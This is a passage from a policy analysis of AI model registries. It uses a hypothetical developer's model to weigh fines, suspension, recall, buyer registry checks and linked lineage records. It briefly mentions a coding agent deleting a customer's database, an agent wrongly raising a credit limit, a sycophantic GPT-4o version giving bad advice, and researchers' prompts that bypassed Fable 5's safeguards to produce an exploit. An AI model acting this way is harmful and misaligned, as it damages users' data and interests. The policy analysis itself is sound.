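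A better form would separate what a company knows immediately from what it has to investigate. Within 72 hours, Larkfield could give the registry numbers of the version and system that were running, the session ID, the time of the incident, and a list of its other products that share those components. It could file the cause later, so it would be less tempted to offer an early explanation like Musk's. New York's office could probably add these fields under its existing powers.

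## Penalties, suspension and recall under each unit

Once an official has traced the deleted database to Larkfield's coding agent, several enforcement powers might apply, each requiring a different record. Only a legal person can pay a fine, so to impose one the official needs the company's entry. To order a suspension, the official has to name a version or a service. A recall covers copies and products that other people already hold, so the official needs a list of deployments. If the law bans customers from using a suspended product, they need a record they can check themselves.

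### New York's two penalty schemes

New York's AI law relies on fines under two separate schemes. The first covers only the disclosure statement, which lists names, addresses, owners and contacts. Under section 1428, as published by the New York State Senate, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected. It can also collect any unpaid share of the scheme's running costs. DIGIT must give notice and hold a hearing, but it does not have to sue.

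The second scheme, in section 1427, the New York State Legislature's *Violations* (2026), allows the attorney general to sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The violations are failing to publish or send a required document, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or compliance, failing to report an incident, and breaking the developer's own safety framework. Morrison Foerster explains that the $10 million and $30 million figures in older articles were the maximums before this year's amendment. The attorney general might also be able to sue over a missing disclosure statement, if it counts as a required document that the developer failed to send.

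These are small sums for a frontier developer. If Larkfield had revenue of $5 billion, a full year without a disclosure statement would cost it $365,000, or about 0.007% of that revenue. The maximum penalty for a first violation under section 1427 would be 0.02%.

Fines under the second scheme also depend on how Larkfield counts versions. Its framework requires a report on Wren for the original March release and another for the November version. If it published neither, the maximum fine would be $4 million: $1 million for the first and $3 million for the second. If Larkfield had also classified the July version as substantially modified, the maximum would be $7 million. A developer that commits to reporting smaller changes therefore risks larger fines.

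Section 1427 applies only to large developers. Saltmarsh, the start-up with a frontier model and no revenue, has to report critical safety incidents but can't be fined under this section for failing to do so.

Neither section mentions suspending a model. Section 1428 lists only financial consequences, even for operating without a current disclosure statement. The attorney general might seek an injunction under the state's general law against persistent illegality in business. The court would then have to specify what Larkfield must stop doing, and it could not use the state's register to do so because the register lists no models.

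### The European Commission's market powers

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can impose much larger fines on providers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Larkfield, 3% would be $150 million. The grounds include breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading information and refusing access for an evaluation.

The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and can fine a provider that does not comply. New York's law has no equivalent. Because the Commission counts all three versions of Wren as one model, an order to withdraw "the model" would stop all of them. It could presumably write a narrower order against the July version, but Larkfield's notification does not list versions, so officials would have to ask Larkfield which ones existed and where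 each was running.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, not for models. Withdrawing a system means preventing its further supply, while recalling it means getting it back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. Recalling a model like Wren is harder to define. Larkfield could switch off its own servers in an afternoon, which would disable every product that calls them. But the insurer that trained a derivative might be running it on its own machines, in which case Larkfield could only ask the insurer to stop.

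### Making buyers check the register

Hadfield would involve customers in enforcement. As in her plan for registering agents, businesses would have to check a model's registration, and she would penalise those that bought its services without doing so. For the bank that uses Larkfield's customer-service agent, this would work as follows:

1. Larkfield registers and gives the bank a registration number.
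2. The bank looks up the number before it signs a contract.
3. The bank's software keeps checking that the registration is valid, perhaps every time it calls the model.
4. If officials find a serious enough danger, they suspend the entry. The next check fails, and the bank has to stop using the service or risk a penalty.

Users come to the registry, so it doesn't have to find every one of them. Developers also have a commercial reason to register, since businesses could not lawfully buy from them otherwise. Hadfield suggests that officials might suspend an entry after one developer discloses a dangerous capability that others have not yet tested for.

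She leaves the technical design open. Suppose that Larkfield's chat assistant accounts for 24 million of its 40 million daily sessions, and that businesses open the other 16 million, each with ten calls to the model. Checking each of those calls would send the registry 160 million queries a day, or about 1,850 a second, for this one developer. A simpler design would have the registry sign a short hourly statement that the entry is valid. Larkfield could attach this to each reply, and the bank's software could check the signature without contacting the registry. A suspension would take effect within an hour. Web servers have long used a similar method to show that their security certificates have not been revoked.

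The scheme also needs a rule for registry outages. If customers' software stops whenever it lacks a recent statement, one failed server could halt thousands of lawful services. If the software keeps running without one, a suspended developer can evade the suspension by no longer attaching statements. A one-day grace period would prevent most accidental shutdowns but let a dangerous model run for another day.

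Hadfield's penalties apply to commercial purchasers, so people using the chat assistant at home would not have to check anything. A suspension would stop those 24 million sessions only if Larkfield obeyed it.

### How much use a suspension would stop

Suppose officials decide to act on 10 August, the day after the database disappeared. The July version of Wren handles 30 million sessions a day, including all 6 million of the coding agent's, and the March version handles the rest of Wren's sessions. The 8-bit copy of the July version serves 20 million of the 30 million, including all of the coding agent's. The customer that lost its database opens 2,000 sessions a day.

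| What officials suspend | What a buyer must be able to identify | Sessions stopped per day | Stopped needlessly, if only the coding agent's prompt was at fault | Missed, if the July weights were at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 8-bit July files | The exact files behind a reply | 20 million | 14 million | 10 million, or 30 million once Larkfield switches to the 16-bit copy |
| The July version | The version behind a reply | 30 million | 24 million | None |
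| The coding agent | The product and its configuration | 6 million | None | 24 million |
| One customer's use of the agent | The customer and the product | 2,000 | None | Almost 30 million |
| Larkfield | The company | 40 million | 34 million | None |

A suspension of the whole company is the easiest for buyers to follow, because the company's name is on the contract. It also does the most damage and leaves customers with no other Larkfield version to use. If officials suspend only the July version, Larkfield can move customers to the March version, provided it has enough machines to run it.

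A buyer can't easily tell which version answered a request. Larkfield can label each reply "Wren July", but the bank would need attestation or a cryptographic proof to verify the label. Penalising the bank for trusting a false label would be unfair. A workable rule would require buyers to check what the label says and developers to make sure it is true, with heavy fines for developers that mislabel.

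If officials have a record of the system's configuration, they may not have to suspend anything. They could order Larkfield to restore the prompt it used before 6 August. All 40 million sessions would continue, and the customer's lawyers could still pursue Larkfield over the database.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced two frontier models off the market without having a register. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.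 LBC reported that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud service to do the same for "all users in all regions".

The letter defined its scope by product name. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes it as covering "Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". But the reported problem was in Fable's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found prompts that bypassed them and got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one.

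Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the repair as a new safety classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. This changed the system, and the company mentions no change to the weights. Officials could in principle have ordered a better filter and left Fable running, but they may have feared that someone would find a broader bypass before the filter was ready, which would have been a reason to stop the whole product.

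Mythos 5 returned before Fable, even though it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Only a few organisations had been using Mythos, so officials could approve them by name. Fable was open to the public and had no comparable list of customers. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

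The letter's legal basis was also uncertain, partly because of what it treated as controlled. Export rules cover the transfer of technology, and Mayer Brown reports that this was the first time Commerce had treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Fable's users sent prompts and got answers but never received the weights, and Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export.

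Commerce could argue that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, so access amounts to a transfer. That argument is doubtful, according to the Harvard Law Review, because people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with effort, yet the rules do not treat showing the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. An order about the weight files would have been easier to defend, but it would have had no effect, since Anthropic wasn't sending the files to users.

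### What federal reviewers examine before a release

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a separate, voluntary review. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies that review to an "AI model" with advanced cyber capabilities. Agencies were to develop classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency was to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could ask about models still under development and give the government access for up to 30 days.

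The order counts the 30 days back from when the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. Press accounts usually count back from public release, which could be considerably later. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

The order does not define "AI model" or mention versions, prompts or filters. If Larkfield submitted the November version in September, then trained it further in October, the order would not settle whether officials should see it again. The detailed framework may settle this, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Anthropic has promised early access to both its models and their safeguards, so government testers may in practice examine something closer to a full system.

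The reported holds on releases have mostly limited which customers could get access. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Stan (2026) wrote in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that approvals were given customer by customer. In July, two unnamed people told CNBC that the administration was now choosing who got access to new models (reproduced in ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the White House approves companies' releases. In September, Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relayed a report that officials wanted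 US systems secured before the companies shared new models with partners.

The denial and the reports could both be accurate if officials never formally approve a model but do ask companies to exclude certain customers. To make such requests, officials need a list of who will use the model. A register of models would not include that list, and officials already knew that GPT-5.6 Sol existed.

### Renaming and relabelled derivatives

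If an order identifies a model only by name, the developer can relaunch the same weights under another name. A register with hashes would expose this if the files had not changed. But Larkfield could convert the July version to a new number format, which would change the hashes, and file it as a new model called "Wren Summer".

Mayer Brown points out that Commerce could publish a control based on technical parameters, which would apply to every model that met them. Renaming a model would not exempt it, but someone would have to test each relaunched model against the parameters.

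If each new entry named its parent, a registry could instead extend any suspension to a model's descendants, so "Wren Summer" would be suspended automatically. Larkfield could lie about the parent, but its own training and conversion records would contradict the entry, and an inspector could look for them. The fine for lying would have to be far higher than New York's $1,000 a day to deter a company with billions in revenue.

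The drawback is that harmless derivatives would be suspended too. If officials suspended the July version because it sometimes deletes files, the insurer's claims model would go offline, along with every customer's adapter trained on that version. Most of these derivatives cannot run commands, so they cannot delete files. Officials could limit the automatic suspension to descendants with the same permissions as the coding agent, but they would need system or deployment entries to identify them.

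### Transfers and foreign developers

Larkfield could also transfer Wren to an affiliate. If officials had suspended Larkfield as a company, the affiliate might keep selling the model under its own name, unless the suspension also covered companies under common control. A suspension attached to the model would still apply, whoever owned it.

Transfers could weaken fines as well. New York's higher maximum applies to a "subsequent violation", and the statute has no rule on whether an affiliate inherits Larkfield's earlier violation. Like the telephone company that bought Wren, an affiliate that had never trained a frontier model might not count as a developer. The original company would still be liable for what it did before the transfer, and DIGIT should at least learn of the transfer from that company's renewed disclosure statement.

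A foreign developer may have nothing in the country for a court to seize. The EU deals with this partly by requiring most providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. That gives officials someone to contact, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay a fine. Hadfield's buyer check is more effective here because it acts on customers. If a foreign company with no American office sold a model to American banks, officials could suspend its registry entry, and the banks would have to stop buying even if the company ignored the officials. Suspension would have very little effect on a company that offered only a free chatbot and had no business customers.

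### Open weights

Nobody can recall open weights in the usual sense, because there is no list of who has copies. Tech Policy Press notes that containing global distribution is not practical once weights are published, and that open-weight models have so far not been subject to export restrictions.

Officials could still make a dangerous open model harder to get and use by ordering large hosting sites to remove files that match its hashes and cloud companies to stop offering it as a service. They could also extend the buyer check to businesses that download a model for internal use. Hadfield leaves this last step open, partly because she considered open models much smaller than GPT-4 and therefore outside her definition of the frontier. That no longer seems a good reason to wait. Anthropic tested other models on the one exploit that Fable 5 had demonstrated, and all of them could reproduce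 it, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series with downloadable weights.

While Fable was offline, then, an attacker who wanted that exploit could have used a model that no government could switch off. Fable was more capable overall, so the suspension may still have prevented something worse. But the suspension could work only because Anthropic had kept the weights. For an open model, officials can rely on a suspension only before the developer publishes the weights, so the registry entry would have to be filed and read before then.

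## Linking several kinds of entry in one registry

One registry can hold separate entries for developers, model lines, versions, artifacts, systems and deployments, with each entry giving the registration number of the one above it. The table shows the minimum information each entry would need and how many entries of each kind Larkfield would have.

| Entry | Points to | Its own minimum fields | Larkfield's total |
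|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Nothing | Legal name, owners, emergency contact | 1 |
| Model line | Developer | Start date and compute of the pre-training run | 1 |
| Version | Model line and parent version | Name, dates in service, added compute and its purpose | 3 |
| Artifact | Version | Number format, hashes, conversion recipe | 6 |
| System configuration | Every artifact it contains | Product name, start and end times, prompts, tools, permissions, filters | Up to 48 a year |
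| Deployment | Product | Deployer, stated use, permissions, number of users, dates | 5,000 |
| Instance (in logs only) | Deployment and configuration | Session ID and time | 40 million a day |

The pointers go upwards because a company knows what it built its product from, but not what other people will build on it later. Larkfield therefore never has to edit Wren's entry when a customer launches something new, and the registry's software can follow the pointers in reverse to list everything below an entry. Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues (2023) made the same choice when they mapped the AI industry in *Ecosystem Graphs*.

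The links between entries don't form a simple tree. A system may contain models from several developers, and a merged model has at least two parents, so both kinds of entry must allow more than one pointer. The insurer's derivative needs a pointer to the July version even though the derivative falls far below the EU's one-third threshold.

A deployment's entry points to a product rather than a specific configuration because configurations change every month, and 5,000 deployments would otherwise need 60,000 updates a year. The configurations' start and end times usually show which one was running on a given day. During a gradual rollout, two can run at once, so the session log also has to record the configuration number, perhaps as part of an instance ID like the one Chan and colleagues propose.

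### One search down and one search up

Suppose engineers establish on 10 August that the July weights sometimes make an agent delete files. An official could search downwards as follows:

1. The July version leads to two artifacts, the 16-bit and 8-bit copies, and to derivatives such as the insurer's model.
2. The artifacts lead to eight system configurations, covering four products in July and August.
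3. The configurations lead to 3,600 of the 5,000 deployments. The other customers are still using the March version.
4. The permissions field shows that 250 of those deployments can run commands. The official telephones these first and sends the rest an ordinary notice.

The upward search starts when a bank customer complains that an AI agent raised their credit limit by mistake. The bank's log records the session, the deployment and the configuration number. The configuration lists the 8-bit July files, which the official can trace to the July version, then to the Wren line, and then to Larkfield. If Larkfield's router had sent the question to another company's cheaper model, the search would end at two developers. If the bank had given the agent a permission it shouldn't have had, the official would have no reason to search past the bank.

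Car regulators can already recall every car that contains a substandard batch of brakes, and when several cars fail in the same way, they can look for a shared part. Bommasani and colleagues report that the American road-safety agency has recalled more than 390 million cars since 1966. They doubted that anyone could reliably notify the users of a faulty AI dataset or model, because nobody was responsible for doing so and the necessary records did not exist.

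### Aircraft designs, aircraft and airlines

Aviation has kept these layers separate for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for a design, an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft built to that design, and an operating certificate for the airline. A firm making a major change to another firm's design needs a supplemental certificate, which is roughly equivalent to a derivative's entry in the registry. The FAA approves what it lists, whereas the registry described here would not.

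Each aircraft also has a tail number, which Chan and colleagues compare to an instance ID. Its maintenance records can cover individual subsystems. If a part fails, investigators can therefore find out whether the airline maintained it badly or whether every aircraft of that type has the same weakness. If the whole type is affected, the FAA can order all owners to inspect or repair the part.

For AI, the model version is the closest thing to an aircraft design, the deployment to an individual aircraft, and the deployer to an airline. This comparison helps show which records to keep separate and explains why suspending one bank's agent should not require suspending Wren, but it is a poor guide to how long a record stays accurate.

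Larkfield can change the coding agent for every customer overnight, whereas an airline modifies its aircraft one at a time and a mechanic signs for the work. A certificate issued to an aircraft in March probably still describes it in August, but the coding agent will have had five new configurations by then. Larkfield can also make repairs faster, since it can restore an old prompt everywhere within hours.

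The bigger difference between aircraft and open-weight models is how easily they can be copied. Building a 747 takes a factory, so the authorities know roughly how many exist, but anyone can copy open weights, and most of the copies in circulation may come from people with no connection to the developer. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the model-sharing site's own report, counts 28,531 conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models to GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, of which Qwen's own team published 54.

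All copies of the July files also have exactly the same weaknesses, so if one deployment goes wrong because of the weights, an official should assume that the others can too. With aircraft, grounding only one can be a sensible response to a fault, because two aircraft of the same type wear differently.

### What researchers have managed to map

Researchers have built partial versions of such a register from public information. In March 2023, a map by Bommasani and colleagues covered 64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications from 63 organisations, with 356 dependencies between them. Research papers usually disclosed what a model was built from, but the dependencies of commercial products were almost entirely unknown.

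*Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin et al., 2026) traces the ancestry of 15 model families by hand, back through datasets, benchmarks and other models. It records 1,161 items and 2,778 dependencies, some of them nine steps from the finished model. The map for one unusually open family, OLMo 3, has 681 items, more than half the total for all 15. This probably reflects how much OLMo's developers disclose more than how complicated their model is.

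Their taxonomy has 13 kinds of dependency, and several of them leave no trace in the weights. They report that an early version of Claude 4 was accidentally trained on hallucinated text from Claude 3 and then produced the same hallucinations. A registry that recorded only the reuse of weights would not link those two models. A registry doesn't need to record all 13 kinds, but it should have separate fields for a model whose weights the developer reused, a model whose outputs it trained on, and a model that the system calls while running.

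The closest thing to a real downward search is *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, by Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026). They started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security scanner had flagged, for example because loading the file could run hidden code. They found the names of 3,757 of these models in more than 5,000 public software projects, and traced the flagged models to 419 fine-tuned derivatives, 185 software packages and over 1,200 running applications. One small text classifier appeared in 449 projects and had 24 derivatives.

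These figures are probably too low. The researchers could search only public code, and they found derivatives through a tag in which uploaders name the base model. In *TensorDex*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 and found usable tags of this kind on just 25.8%. Even among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% had no usable tag. Some tags are also wrong, because uploaders copy another model's description and forget to change it.

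Other studies have linked far more applications, but through shorter chains. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) assembled 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through one model to an application. It left out models that served only as a base for other models, so its chains don't connect Wren to applications built on its derivatives.

According to Hugging Face's 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, the site had 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, with roughly 180 to 210 added each day. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, puts the total across all platforms at more than 300,000. By that count, even a complete record of Hugging Face would miss about half of them.

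Documentation also gets thinner with each generation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models and found that a derivative's description was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives' descriptions contained a phrase showing that software had written them. The models furthest from the original developer therefore tend to have the least documentation, even though investigators need it most for those models.

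### Central filing, company records or a risk threshold

Larkfield's developer, line, version and artifact entries add up to 11. System configurations bring the total to 59, and deployments bring it to 5,059. Sessions would add 14.6 billion records a year. Customers who build their own products on Wren also have their own prompts and tools. If all 5,000 changed these monthly, they would add as many as 60,000 configurations a year.

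The table compares three ways of dividing these records between the government and the companies. For the threshold design, we assume that a deployment counts as risky only if it can run commands or move money. We also assume that 400 deployments meet this test and that they use two of Larkfield's products.

| Design | Filed with the government in a year | Kept by companies | Downward search from the July version |
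|---|---|---|---|
| Everything filed centrally, except sessions | 5,059 entries, plus up to 60,000 customer configurations | Session logs | Immediate |
| Upper levels filed, lower levels open to inspection | 11 entries | Configurations, deployments, session logs | Takes as long as Larkfield takes to answer |
| Lower levels filed only above a risk threshold | 435 entries | Whatever other records companies choose to keep | Immediate for 400 deployments, uncertain for 4,600 |

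Central filing is the fastest way to get answers and doesn't depend on a company's cooperation. The volume is manageable for Larkfield alone, but would be much harder to handle if the registry also required a full entry for every open-weight derivative. Qwen derivatives alone would add between 66,000 and 77,000 entries a year.

Leaving the lower levels with companies saves nearly all of that work, but officials then have to trust records held by the firm they are investigating. McKernon and colleagues point to aviation, where the FAA lets some companies certify parts of their own work and investigators blamed shortcomings in Boeing's certification for recent failures and crashes. They want governments to run a registry themselves, partly so that officials learn how the technology works.

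A hash can deal with part of the trust problem. Each night Larkfield would compute one hash over that day's configuration and deployment records and send it to the registry. If it later rewrote the entry for 6 August to hide a careless prompt, the records would no longer match the hash. Larkfield could still write a false entry on the day or be slow to answer officials' requests. The law would need a deadline for answers, perhaps 24 hours, and officials should send an unannounced request to test it before there is an emergency. They should also require a backup with an independent custodian, in case the company goes bankrupt.

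A threshold works well if the dangerous uses are also the obvious ones. A popularity threshold would be efficient, since The AI Wire reports that 1.5% of Hugging Face's repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, but it could still miss harmful models with few downloads. A permissions threshold would miss the flattering version of GPT-4o, which needed no special access to give people bad advice.

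A mixture is probably best. Larkfield would file its 11 upper entries and the 400 riskier deployments with the registry, and keep its remaining records in a standard format with nightly hashes. Officials could then reach the bank and coding-agent deployments immediately, but would wait a day for those at shoe shops.

### Cost, secrecy and security

Larkfield would have little work to do, since its release software could generate nearly all 59 entries, partly from bills of materials. The work for customers is more of a concern. If each spent half an hour on its entry, the total would be 2,500 hours, much of it in small firms with no interest in AI policy. Larkfield could fill in the product and version automatically, leaving the customer to describe the use and the permissions.

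Linked entries reveal more than separate ones. A list of Wren's deployments, for example, is also a list of Larkfield's customers, which would be valuable to a competitor. McKernon and colleagues propose keeping registry records confidential. Approved officials could see them, but the public could check only whether a particular developer has registered a particular model. This protects trade secrets reasonably well, but it leaves the registry's staff to find any mistakes, as would the confidential filings Hadfield proposes.

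An attacker who knew how to make the July version leak data could use the same searches as an official to find every bank that ran it. This is a strong argument against putting all deployment records in one database, and a reason to leave most of them with companies. Larkfield's own list would still be a target, but someone who stole it would learn nothing about other developers' customers.

Entries also go out of date. In one week of March 2023, companies announced more than a dozen products that depended on GPT-4. Bommasani and colleagues did not expect to keep their map current on their own, so they invited volunteers to contribute. A registry could do better by comparing deployment entries with Larkfield's billing accounts every month and querying any customer that was paying without an entry or had an entry but had stopped paying.

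The hardest objection to answer is that linking entries can create false confidence, because a diagram full of links looks reliable even when people have guessed half of them. Software can't yet fill in missing parents dependably. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, tried to infer each model's parent from the probabilities the model gave to known training examples. They identified the right parent 74% of the time in test families that mostly had seven members. If the errors were independent, three links in a row would all be right only about 40% of the time. The method also requires a list of every task used in the fine-tuning, which an investigator often won't have.

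A registry should record whether a company declared each link between entries, an inspector confirmed it or software inferred it. It should also distinguish kinds of missing information, as Bommasani and colleagues did. A blank parent field could mean that the model has no parent, that the developer won't name it or that nobody has asked, and an official would respond differently to each.

### The most damaging broken link

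Some broken links are easy to repair. If an artifact's entry doesn't name its version, Larkfield's training records will show which of the three versions is right. If the line's entry omits the developer, the name can be found on every customer's contract.

A missing link from a deployment to the configuration it was running does much more damage. If the bank's entry lists only "an AI assistant", the upward search stops at the first step. A downward search from the July version also leaves out the bank, with no sign that anything is missing, so nobody warns the bank. This kind of link is also among the most likely to break, because there are thousands of them and each joins two companies' records. It may be impossible to reconstruct later if Larkfield has replaced the configuration and neither company kept a log.

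A missing link higher up can hide more deployments. If the coding agent's configuration didn't list the July files, the search would miss every customer using that agent. But Larkfield's servers would still have a record of which files they loaded, and an official could get it with one request to Larkfield.

In the Medicare breach, the missing link was even lower in the chain. Nothing connected the event to a deployment, so even a complete register would not have given the portal's operators a starting point for tracing it. A registry that can check only one kind of link should check those at the bottom, by confirming that deployments name the right product and that their logs identify the session and the configuration.
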